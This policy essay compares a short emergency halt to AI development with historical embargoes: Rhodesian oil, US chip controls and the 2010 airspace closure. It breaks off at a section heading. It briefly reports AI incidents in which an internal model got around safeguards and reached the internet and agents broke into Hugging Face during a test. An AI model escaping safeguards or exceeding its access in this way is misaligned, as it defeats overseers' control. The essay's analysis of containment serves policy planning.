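# Would a short emergency halt to AI erode the way embargoes do?

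## What an embargo and a short AI halt have in common, and what they do not

An embargo bans trade in certain goods with a country, usually to make its government change course. Embargoes tend to weaken over months or years as traders find other suppliers, ships sail under other flags, and states that backed the ban put little effort into enforcing it. An emergency halt to AI would be shorter and narrower. Some AI companies would stop some of their work for days or weeks because something had gone badly wrong or looked about to.

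How long a halt would hold affects how officials should plan for an AI emergency. If it would probably leak within hours, they should put their effort elsewhere, such as hardening the systems that a dangerous AI might attack. If it would probably hold for three weeks, engineers would have that long to find and repair the fault. The question also bears on current proposals for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability. Yet in the same essay, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports, he asked for the US government to have the power to halt development temporarily for safety reasons. These positions are consistent only if a brief or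 narrow halt can work where a long and general one cannot.

Embargo decay is the gradual loss of an embargo's effect as suppliers, carriers and states find ways round it or stop enforcing it. An emergency suspension, or halt, is a stop to named AI activities, meant to last days or weeks, that an authority orders or several parties agree to in response to an acute danger. Defection is continuing or resuming a suspended activity, openly or in secret, despite having agreed or having a duty to stop. A non-participant is a state or firm that never agreed to the restriction and has no duty under it. A non-participant that carries on has not defected, though it may do just as much damage.

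Embargoes and AI halts share the same basic weakness. Both ask participants to give up something profitable that others might not give up, and both work only as long as enough participants expect the others to comply. Anyone who cheats undetected keeps the profit. Non-participants can also supply what the participants withhold, so the choice of whom to include at the start may decide whether an embargo or halt works, even before anyone cheats.

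### What a halt would switch off

Compute means the AI chips that train or run AI models, and the data centres and power those chips need. Training creates or improves a model. The chips process vast amounts of data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Inference is running a finished model. It happens every time a model answers a user's question, and at every step when an AI agent writes code or operates other software on its own.

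Training an AI model takes far more hardware than running it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that training a frontier model takes perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the most common type of AI chip. The same model can then run on a cluster of only a few. The weights are also easy to move. For the leading open models, whose developers publish the weights, Barnett gives a size of about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

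Developers routinely save checkpoints, which are saved states of a training run from which they can restart it, so that a chip failure doesn't lose weeks of work. Checkpoints make a halt easier to accept, because a developer who stops loses only the idle time and whatever the chips had done since the last save. But they also let a developer who wants to defect resume the run almost exactly where it left off.

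### Four kinds of halt

People who argue about "pausing AI" often mean quite different things, and a halt that fits one emergency may do nothing for another.

The narrowest kind of halt withdraws one deployed model from its users. It responds to a fault in a particular product, such as a newly found way around the safeguards that keep a model from helping with cyberattacks. That was the US government's stated reason for the order that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced the following month by two members of the US House of Representatives, centres on such orders. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Department of Homeland Security could first tell a company to limit access to a system, reduce its computing power or disable one capability, and would move to suspension or full shutdown only if the danger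 warranted it. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

A developer that withdraws a model still has the weights and may still use the model internally, and a rival may sell one with the same abilities. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous systems, argues more generally that many actors control AI agents, so stopping an activity in one place may leave it going in another. Withdrawal also does not help when the danger comes from internal use. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal test.

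When an emergency is confined to one company, such as a model that escapes its controls during development or security too weak to protect the weights from theft, the fitting halt is to stop that firm's training, along with any testing and internal use of the model that is part of the problem. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes two recent stops by single firms. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026 after an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet. Anthropic postponed the start of its next training run from November to January, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Only OpenAI's pause was an emergency suspension in the sense used here, since Anthropic's was a precaution with a set end date. Competitors could continue their work in both cases.

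Governments might stop all frontier training if they feared that the next generation of models would be dangerous whoever built it, perhaps because tests suggested that slightly stronger models could automate AI research and so speed up the development of their successors. Existing models would keep working, so customers would notice little, and that probably makes such a halt easier politically than its breadth suggests. Most published designs, though, are for much longer restrictions. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* presents a plan from more than two dozen researchers for a stop of about ten years, during which factories would make only chips that can run approved models but are of little use for training new ones. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on the compute that anyone may use for a training run, which the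 parties raise once they have met a set condition. Neither is an emergency measure, but Finke's cap, like every short halt, needs an exit condition, which is a stated test that must be met before a suspended activity may resume.

The widest kind of halt stops inference as well as training. It is meant for an emergency in which a dangerous system is already running, perhaps in an unknown number of copies. A ban on training is close to useless at that point. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) say in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that governments have to concentrate on inference once developers have trained dangerous systems. They think shutting down a system that runs only in data centres is technically fairly straightforward, but they are unsure that anyone could do it if the system has spread to personal computers.

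Stopping all inference would also be by far the most expensive halt, because it would switch off services that people and businesses use every day. Barnett treats powering down the chips, with inspectors from rival states checking that they stay off, as a last resort. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that if officials relax containment before they have removed the threat, the original conditions return. A halt of inference can therefore hold perfectly for its full term and still achieve nothing if nobody uses the time to find and disable the system.

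### How to time a halt

Four durations make it possible to compare an oil embargo with a stop to a training run.

Time to impose is how long an activity takes to stop after the decision to restrict it. In an AI emergency, this might matter more than anything that happens later. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, point out that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. They also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should set off an emergency response. Time to impose excludes any delay before the decision, and that delay could be long. Anadolu reports that the Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to tell the government about an incident, which is longer than some halts would last. Chatham House, the London policy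 institute, recommends that governments draft agreements and emergency powers in advance, because decision-makers in a crisis have too little time to negotiate from scratch.

Time to first breach runs from the start of a restriction to its first violation. Detection lag runs from a breach until those who could respond discover it. Time to failure runs from the start of a restriction until it no longer serves its purpose.

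Some restrictions fail at the first breach, but an embargo can keep working long after it. Suppose a country imports 100,000 barrels of oil a day and its suppliers cut it off. The first smuggled tanker docks on day 20. By the end of the third month, smugglers are landing 10,000 barrels a day, a leak of 10%. The country is still short of 90,000 barrels a day, and its factories are closing. The embargo stops working only on day 700, when 60,000 barrels a day are getting through and the government ends rationing.

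Now suppose that twenty data centres each run one copy of an AI system that has been breaking into hospital networks. Their operators all switch it off within six hours of the order. On day 3, two of them switch it back on because customers are paying for it, and the authorities find out a day later. This leak is also 10%, but one copy is enough to break into a hospital, so the halt has failed.

| | Oil embargo | Halt to one dangerous system |
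|---|---|---|
| Time to impose | 14 days | 6 hours |
| Time to first breach | 20 days | 3 days |
| Detection lag | 30 days | 1 day |
| Size of the leak | 10% after three months | 10% on day 3 |
| Time to failure | 700 days | 3 days |

Whether three days was long enough is a separate question. If engineers had fixed the security holes in the hospital networks by day 2, the halt would have served its purpose before anyone broke it.

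A stop to all frontier training falls somewhere between these two. A company breaches the halt when it restarts a training run, but a run can take weeks or months, and the dangerous model doesn't exist until the run has got far enough. The other participants can step in before then if they detect the restart soon enough. They have less time if the last checkpoint was close to completion. The halt can also fail without a breach, if a non-participant keeps running what everyone else has switched off.

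The historical record is also hard to interpret because many short suspensions end when the people in charge lift them. If a nine-day halt is lifted without a violation, we know only that its time to failure was more than nine days. Exit conditions would at least make it clear whether such an ending was a success or a retreat, but lawmakers have rarely written them. Of forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specifies when operation may resume.

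### Stopping a flow and idling a stock

The main structural difference between an embargo and a halt is what each interrupts. An embargo stops a flow of goods. To restore it, someone has to find a willing seller, arrange transport and payment, and disguise the cargo's destination. Building this new route takes time, but once it exists, each shipment is easier than the last. This would explain why embargoes decay instead of collapsing on the first day.

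A halt idles a stock of equipment already bought and installed. Restarting it doesn't require a new supply route, because the chips are in their racks and the checkpoint is on disk. The operator needs only power and a decision to restart.

AI policy also includes restrictions on flows, notably export controls on chips, and these do resemble embargoes. Barnett thinks it is considerably easier to track the production of new chips than to track chips already sold and distributed. Barnett and colleagues describe a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips, which rival states could verify relatively easily. But a restriction on new chips would do almost nothing in an emergency that has to be over in two weeks. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI compute will grow tenfold in two years, which works out to between 4 and 5% every two weeks, so a complete ban on new chips would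 still leave more than 95% of the compute there would have been without it. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful life of chips at one to three years, so the installed chips would not wear out in time to help, and a short halt has to apply to those chips directly.

Someone could break a halt much faster than an embargo, possibly within hours, because restarting takes so little preparation. But the slow processes that wear down long restrictions, such as improvement in algorithms, would barely get started. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, which would make a fixed limit on training compute largely ineffective within a few years. Over two weeks, the same rates reduce the compute needed by roughly 4 to 15%. Barnett therefore expects that governments would have to restrict AI research as well only if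 they wanted to restrain progress for more than a few months.

The distinction is not absolute. A defector whose own data centre is under watch could copy the weights to a hidden cluster or rent chips abroad. Like a smuggler, the defector would be building a new route, though model weights are much easier to move than physical goods. This might not take long for inference, which needs few chips.

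The hypothesis is that a short AI halt would hold unless somebody with the equipment decided to switch it on, and would break at that point, whereas embargoes weaken gradually. If so, a planner can learn little about how long a halt would last from the months or years that embargoes took to weaken, though the reasons people had for cheating may still apply. An embargo that leaked heavily in its first days would count against the hypothesis, because it would suggest that building routes around an embargo was never much of an obstacle. So would a short suspension that weakened gradually through widening exemptions, because it would suggest that idle equipment can also come back into use gradually.

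## How soon embargoes leaked: Rhodesian oil and AI chips

Accounts of failed embargoes usually measure the decline in years, so they don't show when the first banned cargo got through. Newspapers, parliamentary answers and declassified files let us follow the oil embargo on Rhodesia almost week by week from its first day.

### Closing the pipeline

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a British colony whose white minority government declared independence on 11 November 1965 to avoid majority rule. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, had publicly ruled out an invasion and relied on economic pressure. *The Beira Patrol* (Mobley 2002), a history drawn from declassified British files, describes a British intelligence assessment from October 1965 which found that even a full trade embargo would not cripple the Rhodesian economy by itself. Wilson nevertheless predicted on 10 January 1966 that sanctions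 might end the rebellion "within a matter of weeks rather than months".

Britain imposed the oil embargo on 17 December 1965. Rhodesia was landlocked, and its crude oil came by ship to Beira, a port in the Portuguese colony of Mozambique, then through a pipeline of nearly 190 miles to the country's only refinery. No oil entered Beira after 17 December and none reached the refinery after 31 December, as David Owen, by then foreign secretary, later told Parliament (Hansard, 1978). The embargo therefore took two weeks to close this route for good.

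Portugal never agreed to the embargo, and part of this early success was luck. About 14,000 tons of crude was still in the pipeline when the tankers stopped coming, and the Rhodesians asked the pipeline's owner to pump it through. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Oil To Remain In Pipeline*, the company's board met in Lisbon on 5 January and refused. A company official called the decision purely commercial. The oil would stay in the pipeline until Rhodesia could find tankers to bring more.

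Rhodesia still had fuel after it lost the refinery, because it had large reserves and had begun rationing petrol around the end of December. *Submission to British Government Inquiry* (1977), by two campaign groups, the Anti-Apartheid Movement and the Haslemere Group, puts the stockpile at almost six months' supply at the reduced rate of consumption. If that is right, Rhodesia had until about June to find another source. Zambia, its northern neighbour, had depended on the same refinery, and its shortage shows how much the stockpile mattered. Two weeks after Rhodesia stopped supplying it, Zambia had enough oil for eight days, and Britain, the United States and Canada had to fly fuel in.

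### Petrol over Beit Bridge

Replacement fuel came from South Africa by road, crossing the border at Beit Bridge. The first trucks carried gifts of petrol from South African sympathisers. The Press' *Petrol for Rhodesia* (1966), a New Zealand newspaper report from that March, dates the first gifts to January, which means they arrived between 15 and 45 days after the ban. The Press' *Oil Coming In, Smith Says* (1966), published on 19 January, day 33, reports a claim by Ian Smith, the Rhodesian prime minister, that oil was already coming in. Smith had strong reason to exaggerate, and the article adds that most informed observers thought the position far more critical than it looked.

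There may have been an earlier breach, on day 11. The campaigners' submission repeats an allegation by a Zimbabwean nationalist party, the United African National Council, that the American oil company Mobil decided on 25 December to obey US sanctions rules and stop supplying Rhodesia. According to the party, a manager from Shell's Rhodesian company then went to Mozambique to seal Mobil's installations there, and Mobil gave way on 28 December. The party made the claim in 1977, and nothing from the time confirms it.

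On 25 January, South Africa's prime minister, Hendrik Verwoerd, told parliament that his government would take no part in boycotts, according to *Dr Verwoerd's High Stakes* (Uys, 1966), a report from Cape Town for The Spectator. He left traders legally free to sell petrol to Rhodesia or give it away. His government could stay officially neutral while everybody else in the country helped. Uys thought Verwoerd had strong reasons for this. If sanctions brought down Smith's government, South Africa's enemies would have proof that sanctions worked, and South Africa would lose a buffer state.

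The traffic grew fast after that. On 5 February, day 50, a South African newspaper reported three or four fuel tankers a day crossing at Beit Bridge. By 24 February more than 40,000 gallons a day were crossing, according to The Press' *Oil Ban Circumvented* (1966), which relayed a London Sunday Times report. The report put Rhodesia's needs under rationing at 70,000 to 83,000 gallons a day, so ten weeks after the ban the road was supplying roughly half of them. The flow had dropped the previous weekend because South African oil companies, worried about repercussions, had reportedly decided to restrict sales, but within days they went ahead with them.

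Moving fuel by truck was expensive, so the suppliers soon began sending oil to Lourenço Marques, Mozambique's other main port, and on by train. The Anti-Apartheid Movement and Haslemere Group cite an estimate that by March 1966 between 140,000 and 160,000 gallons a day were entering from Mozambique, which they equate with Rhodesia's normal consumption. Mobley gives a later date for imports meeting Rhodesia's needs. In September a British minister reported that 220,000 gallons a day were coming in, against a need of 200,000 under strict rationing.

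These estimates of what Rhodesia needed can't all be right, since the September figure for need under rationing is higher than the campaigners' figure for normal consumption. Perhaps some count only petrol and others count every oil product. Each source's comparison of supply with need is more reliable than its totals. By that measure, Rhodesia was getting about half the fuel it needed under rationing in late February, and all of it at some point between March and September.

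| Date | Days since the ban | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 1965 | 14 | Crude oil stops reaching the refinery |
| January 1966 | 15 to 45 | South Africans begin sending gifts of petrol |
| 5 February | 50 | Three or four fuel tankers a day cross from South Africa |
| 24 February | 69 | Road supply reaches about half of the rationed need |
| March | 74 to 104 | Supply through Mozambique equals normal consumption, on the campaigners' figures |
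| September | 258 to 287 | Supply exceeds the rationed need, on the British government's figures |

Even with a secure supply, Rhodesians still faced higher petrol prices and rationing. In May 1966 the government raised the price of petrol by 27% and introduced a new coupon system, although the minister responsible insisted in The Press' *Sure Of Rhodesia’s Oil Supplies* (1966) that the country had enough. The Press' *Rhodesian Rationing* (1967) reported that the government had extended rationing indefinitely in February 1967. By the measures in the sources, rationing outlasted the shortage, perhaps because imported petrol had to be bought with foreign currency that Rhodesia wanted for other things.

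Britain noticed the leak within about three or four weeks, if the first petrol crossed in early or mid-January. Press reports of tanker trucks alarmed Wilson in the first week of February, and on 12 February staff from the British embassy in South Africa began watching the border around the clock from a car parked near the gate. On 16 February Wilson demanded urgent steps against traders who were getting round the embargo "with increasing effectiveness". Three days later he protested to the South African ambassador. The reply, recorded in Hansard (1966), was that South Africa did not participate in boycotts. Knowing about the traffic did not enable Britain to stop it, because the people responsible lived in a country that had never agreed to the embargo.

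Much of this early traffic did not strictly breach the embargo, because South African well-wishers and traders were not participants in it. The local subsidiaries of British and American oil companies come closest to being defectors, since their parent companies answered to governments that supported the embargo.

### The tanker and the naval patrol

While petrol was crossing the bridge, the British government was worried about tankers. In late February the Rhodesian commerce minister announced that one would soon reach Beira, and he later said that its arrival would win the economic war. By then British officials had investigated 32 reports of suspicious tankers since early January, and in every case the ship was innocent or did not exist. On 1 March Britain set up a naval patrol off Beira, with interceptions to begin on 4 March, eleven weeks after the ban.

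A real tanker, the Greek-flagged Joanna V, appeared almost at once. She had gone from the Persian Gulf through the Suez Canal to Rotterdam, then turned south as if to go back around Africa. Her owner had a contract to deliver 27 cargoes, about a year's supply for Rhodesia. The existing UN resolution was voluntary, so Britain needed Greece's permission to use force, and Greece refused to let the navy divert her. On 5 April HMS Plymouth could only follow the tanker into Beira while the world's press watched.

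Closing the legal gap took four days. Britain lobbied the UN Security Council for a binding resolution, and on 9 April the Council adopted *Resolution 221 (1966)* by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. The resolution authorised Britain to stop ships carrying oil for Rhodesia to Beira, by force if necessary, and to arrest the Joanna V if it unloaded its oil there. Owen later told Parliament that no oil had entered Beira since the first day of the embargo, so the most famous breach probably delivered no oil to Rhodesia.

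Britain had deliberately written the resolution to cover only one port, leaving out Lourenço Marques and South Africa. Wilson's government feared that a wider text would lead to a confrontation with South Africa, where British companies had large investments. The number of ships needed was another obstacle. The navy calculated that blockading both of Mozambique's main ports would take six or seven frigates on station, and that blockading every port in Mozambique and South Africa would take seven aircraft carriers and at least sixty frigates once it allowed for ships in transit and refit. Closing just the two Mozambican ports would not have cut off the oil, because it could still come overland from South Africa.

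So the patrol guarded a route that was already shut. It stayed until 1975, and no ship tried to defy it after an incident with a French tanker in 1967. Ministers could fairly claim some success. One told Parliament in July 1967 that the patrol had kept the refinery closed and forced Rhodesia to buy more expensive fuel and keep rationing it (Hansard, 1967). Owen added in 1978 that lifting the patrol would have looked like recognition of Smith's government.

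How soon the embargo failed therefore depends on its purpose. Wilson hoped in January 1966 that it would make Rhodesia run out of fuel within weeks, and by that measure it had failed probably by the spring and by the autumn at the latest. But it went on making oil more expensive and showing disapproval for years.

### How the oil companies hid the trade

Officials could see within weeks that fuel was crossing the border, but they took much longer to find out who was selling it. According to Owen's account of the official inquiry by Thomas Bingham and S. M. Gray, which reported in 1978, the government began to suspect British companies only towards the end of 1967. Until then it had mostly blamed the French company that later became Total.

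Earlier hints included a South African newspaper photograph of 5 February 1966, which showed a Rhodesian tanker with the P of BP's badge faintly visible through thin grey paint. Eleven days later somebody saw the same truck with the badge completely painted out. The campaigners also quoted Robert Good, then the American ambassador in Zambia, who believed that BP had been the first to supply Rhodesia and Shell the second. The campaigners were careful not to accuse the head offices in London, and they thought the South African subsidiaries might have been acting within British law.

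Oil was already reaching Rhodesia when the elaborate concealment began. In mid-1966, according to internal Mobil documents that the submission summarises, the oil companies' South African subsidiaries began selling through a chain of intermediaries, some of which existed only on paper. The oil travelled in unmarked rail tank cars. If anyone asked, a subsidiary could say that it sold only to South African firms and did not know what they did with the product. According to one of the documents, the scheme cost very little to run. It had been running for ten years when an American church group published the papers in 1976.

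By 1968 the British government knew about another arrangement and let it continue. From 1967 Total supplied Rhodesia directly, and Shell and BP compensated Total with oil in South Africa, so that no British-registered company was part of the supply line. According to a later account by Owen, carried by the Zimbabwean news site The Insider, the companies fully explained this swap to the government in 1968, and the government took no steps to prosecute anyone. The swap lapsed in 1971.

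Owen argued in 1978 that the swap had made no difference to Rhodesia, since other companies would have filled any gap. He cited a BP employee's memorandum recording that Esso had offered in 1970 to supply the whole Rhodesian market at a heavy discount. He may well be right about the quantity of oil, but a government that tolerates a breach by its own companies has little standing to demand compliance from others. The Bingham inquiry found that enforcement problems became plainer through 1967 even as ministers kept proposing ways to tighten the embargo. Late that year, after the devaluation of the pound, they put off any further tightening.

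### AI chips: redesign, rental and smuggling

US export controls on AI chips for China give a second set of dates. These are much less precise than the Rhodesian ones because they come from official announcements, company statements and press reports, and there was no single bridge where observers could watch shipments cross.

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department published rules requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. About a month later Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its restricted A100 with the connection to other chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second to get under the limit. Nvidia had somewhat longer than a month for the redesign, because US officials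 had warned it in August that it would need licences for the A100. A slowed version of its next chip, the H800, followed in March 2023. The United States extended the rules to both slowed chips in October 2023, so Nvidia could sell such chips to China without a licence for about eleven months.

Selling an A800 was legal because the seller had designed the chip to fall just outside the rule. The drafters of an AI halt would face the same problem if they defined the forbidden activity by a numerical limit, such as the amount of compute in a single training run, because a developer could keep each run just below it.

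Chinese companies that needed computing power, but didn't need the chips to be in any particular place, could get around the 2022 controls from the first day by renting. The rules restricted the export of hardware and did not generally prevent a Chinese company from paying a data centre in another country to use the same chips.

Smuggling is the route whose start is hardest to date. By June 2023, eight months after the rules appeared, reporters could find small vendors in Shenzhen offering A100s. The trade must have begun earlier, and estimates of its later size vary widely because customs records omit chips that nobody intercepts. A few chips from a market stall are far fewer than the 10,000 or more that Barnett thinks a frontier training run needs. The first breach of the chip controls therefore came well before a breach large enough to defeat their purpose.

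The US government also loosened the controls itself. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules. About three months later the government told Nvidia it would grant them.

### Sanctions over the years

Two cases are too few to show how soon embargoes usually leak. Economists have studied many more, but mostly to find out how long sanctions remain able to change a government's conduct.

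Dizaji and van Bergeijk (2012), in *Early phase success and long run failure of economic sanctions*, start from a set of sanctions imposed since 1945. Of those that succeeded, 41% did so within a year and another 14% in the second year. Of those that failed, only 23% lasted less than two years. The pattern fits the idea that sanctions lose force with time, but it would also appear if they never weakened. Governments that are easy to persuade would give in at once, leaving only those that were stubborn from the beginning still under sanctions after two years.

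The two economists also offer a mechanism. A country that trades freely specialises in what it makes best and imports the rest. An embargo on all trade at first leaves the country with too much of what it used to export and too little of what it used to import, so living standards are lowest then. They partly recover as the country moves workers and machines into making the missing goods.

This adjustment also makes giving in less attractive. A country that has rebuilt its industries around the embargo would have to pay to rebuild them again for free trade. For both reasons, the target's incentive to comply is strongest at the beginning.

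To test this, the economists used 48 years of annual data, from 1961 to 2008, on Iran, whose government depended heavily on oil exports. They built 20 small vector autoregressions, which are statistical models in which each variable depends on its own past and on the past of the others. Each model combined a measure of oil income per person, two economic variables such as imports and government spending, and an index of how democratic the country's institutions were. They represented sanctions as a sudden fall in oil income and traced the effect on the other variables.

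The working paper finds significant effects on the economy and the political system only in the first two to four years. The published version, *Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions* (Dizaji and van Bergeijk, 2013), finds that the push towards democracy is significant only in the first two years and turns negative after six or seven. The result is suggestive, but the models treat a boycott like any other fall in oil income. Smugglers can't recover revenue lost to a drop in the oil price by finding another route, so the models provide very little evidence about evasion.

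Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, review a much wider body of research and draw on a database of 1,547 sanctions cases from 1950 to 2023. They find that the damage to target countries is large and often long-lasting, and in some studies it continues even after the sanctions end. This suggests that not every embargo fades to nothing. But they also describe how countries adapt. Sanctions on Iran raised its output in some farming sectors by up to 30%, and Russia found new buyers for its oil after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. China and India took 26% of Russia's crude exports in 2021 and close to 75% in the first quarter of 2023.

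The Russian figures show how much can change in about a year when big buyers stay outside the sanctions. Felbermayr and colleagues note that each outside country may gain little from the diverted trade, even though together they replace much of what the target has lost. They also report that sanctions hurt the target more when many countries impose them than when only one does.

None of this research can date an embargo's first breach, because the Iranian data have one observation a year and researchers usually count sanctions by the year too. In yearly data, Rhodesia's 1966 would be a single point. The scarcity in January, the trucks in February and the surplus in September would average out to a moderate oil shortage.

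### What set the pace

Rhodesia almost immediately found a third party willing to help it get oil. Verwoerd, South Africa's prime minister, declared his position in the sixth week of the embargo, and newspapers were reporting regular truck traffic eleven days later. Private sympathisers had started helping even earlier. Getting around the chip controls did not require a third party at first, because the American company whose products they restricted was offering a lawful alternative within about a month.

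The routes also took less time to set up than the comparison with smuggling suggests. The road over Beit Bridge and the railway from Lourenço Marques already existed. Rhodesia's suppliers had to arrange only trucks, storage and eventually false paperwork, and they improved all of these while the oil was moving. In 1966 Shell, BP and Mobil financed a 100,000-gallon depot ten miles south of the bridge. A direct rail link from South Africa did not open until September 1974. An embargo can thus keep weakening for years after a breach first makes it ineffective.

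Declining enforcement, by contrast, explains little about the first weeks. Britain had decided from the outset not to force the issue of policing the South African border, so its enforcement there did not decline. Weak enforcement mattered later, when ministers learned about the swap in 1968 and let it continue. The same is true of chips, since Washington reversed its position on the H20 almost three years after the first rules.

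The dates support the suspicion that first breaches come much sooner than the usual figures for embargo decay. Dizaji and van Bergeijk measure fading effects in years, but South African petrol reached Rhodesia within about six weeks, and half of the rationed need was arriving within ten. Even six weeks may overstate how long the embargo could hold under pressure, because Rhodesia had months of fuel in storage and no need to hurry. If it had had only eight days of supply, as Zambia did, it would presumably have brought in fuel by truck sooner or given in.

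Still, Rhodesian oil did not leak heavily in the first few days, which gives some support, though less than it seems to, to the idea that restarting idle equipment is quicker than finding a new supply. The bridge was standing and the South African refineries were running on 17 December, just as the chips would be in their racks on the first day of an AI halt. For at least part of those six weeks, the oil was held up because people in South Africa had not yet decided that they could sell it safely. The oil companies briefly lost their nerve in February, which shows that they were still making that decision two months into the embargo, when half of Rhodesia's rationed fuel was about to depend on it.

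## The closure of European airspace in April 2010

When ash from an Icelandic volcano drifted over Europe in April 2010, air traffic controllers could ground almost every airliner by refusing it clearance. No government in the path of the ash offered airlines a way round, whereas Britain could not stop petrol reaching Rhodesia through a country that had never joined the embargo. Most British airspace stayed shut for a little over five days. It reopened while the volcano was still erupting, because regulators had changed the rule on how much ash was safe.

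### Why the rule allowed almost no ash

Volcanic ash can melt inside a jet engine and stick to the turbine. *Volcanic Ash in the Atmosphere and Risks for Civil Aviation* (Alexander, 2013) describes two Boeing 747 flights, one near Indonesia in 1982 and the other near Alaska, on which ash stopped all four engines. Both crews restarted engines and landed.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, advised pilots to "avoid, avoid, avoid" ash at any concentration. Following this advice had cost airlines little, since most ash clouds drifted over quiet airspace and pilots could fly around them, so nobody had needed to find out how much ash an engine could withstand.

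Forecasters still needed a threshold for the edge of the cloud, so they mapped the area where they predicted at least 0.2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air. That area became the no-fly zone. According to FlightGlobal, Padhraic Kelleher, head of airworthiness at the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's safety regulator, later told a conference in Iceland that his agency had not known at the time whether aircraft could safely tolerate more.

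Each country's authorities decided whether to close their own airspace, as no European body had the power to close the whole continent's. Most of them were following ICAO's protocols, as Alemanno (2010) notes in *The European Volcanic Ash Crisis*. Eurocontrol, an organisation of 38 states that manages the flow of air traffic, passed on their restrictions and arranged conference calls. Since the authorities were applying much the same rule to the same ash cloud, they closed their airspace one after another as it moved.

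The explosive eruption began on the morning of 14 April, and Norway and Scotland restricted flights that day. At 09:50 on 15 April NATS, the company that runs British air traffic control, announced that it would allow only emergency flights in UK controlled airspace from midday (NATS, *Volcanic incident updates made in April 2010*, 2010). The restriction took about two hours to impose, counting from that announcement.

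Within days, more than 20 countries had declared airspace unavailable. The closures also disrupted airports that were still open. According to FlightGlobal, Zurich filled up with delayed aircraft and began refusing diverted flights.

### From eruption to reopening

The table uses Eurocontrol's daily counts, which Alexander reproduces. The shortfall is the approximate difference from the same day a week earlier.

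| Date in April | Flights in Europe | Shortfall | Main event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 | 28,087 | none | Eruption begins; first restrictions |
| Thursday 15 | 20,842 | 7,700 | UK controlled airspace closes at midday |
| Friday 16 | 11,659 | 16,900 | Germany closes airspace |
| Saturday 17 | 5,335 | 17,300 | Closures reach northern Italy and Ukraine |
| Sunday 18 | 5,204 | 19,800 | British Airways test flight |
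| Monday 19 | 9,330 | 18,800 | Transport ministers agree to reopen in stages |
| Tuesday 20 | 13,101 | 14,400 | Most of Europe reopens, then the UK at night |
| Wednesday 21 | 21,916 | 6,200 | Only parts of the north remain closed |
| Thursday 22 | 27,284 | 1,300 | Traffic is close to normal |

The shortfalls total about 102,000 flights, a little below the 108,000 cancellations that Alexander gives for the whole crisis. The European Commission's *Volcanic ash cloud crisis* (2010) put the number at more than 100,000 and reported that more than 10 million people were unable to travel.

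NATS closed the airspace for a few hours at a time, rather than for several days at once, and extended the restriction whenever a new forecast still showed ash. These short closures let some aircraft use Manchester on Friday morning before the restrictions returned.

Work on a new rule started that Friday, the second day of the closure. According to the CAA's *A history of ash and aviation*, the regulator set up international conference calls with almost 100 organisations to ask whether aircraft could safely fly through slightly denser ash. The engine manufacturers mattered most because they knew what their engines could withstand. On Sunday they asked for more data before they would agree to anything.

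A research aircraft went up on Thursday to measure the cloud. On Sunday a British Airways 747 flew from Heathrow to Cardiff along a route that a research aircraft had previously flown, so engineers could compare any damage with the amount of ash measured there. Without that measurement, they could learn little from an undamaged engine. The CAA (2010), which oversaw the flight, said that other reported test flights had not allowed this comparison, and an Airbus test engineer made the same point at the Iceland conference.

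The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, estimated that airlines lost roughly $400 million a day from 17 to 19 April and more than $1.7 billion in revenue overall, according to AVweb's *Icelandic Volcano’s Ash Cloud Impact, By The Numbers*. A European Commission official later put the airlines' direct losses at €1.7 billion, then worth $2.3 billion, about a third more than IATA's figure.

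Over the weekend the Commission, Eurocontrol and the Spanish government, which held the EU presidency, drew up a plan for reopening. Transport ministers approved it by video conference on Monday. The plan replaced the single forbidden area with three zones based on the density of ash. *Ministers approve progressive, coordinated opening of European airspace* (Agence Europe, 2010) reported that national authorities and experts from all 38 Eurocontrol countries had recommended the plan unanimously. The new zones took effect at 06:00 on Tuesday.

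Most of Europe reopened that day, but much of Britain stayed shut because not all the manufacturers had agreed to a higher limit. The weather forecast did not allow it to reopen either. On Monday afternoon NATS had reported that the eruption was weakening, but by that night it had strengthened again and a new ash cloud was heading for the UK.

At 17:30 on Tuesday the CAA's board held an emergency meeting and set the safe limit at 2 milligrams per cubic metre, ten times the old boundary. Airlines would have to inspect engines and airframes between flights. NATS began lifting restrictions at 21:34, five days and nine and a half hours after the midday closure. The CAA's *Statement on Icelandic volcanic eruption* (2010) said that the remaining no-fly zones would be "very much smaller" than the restrictions they replaced. Thinning ash accounted for some of the improvement elsewhere in Europe,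 but over Britain most of it came from the new limit.

### Why airlines lobbied instead of flying

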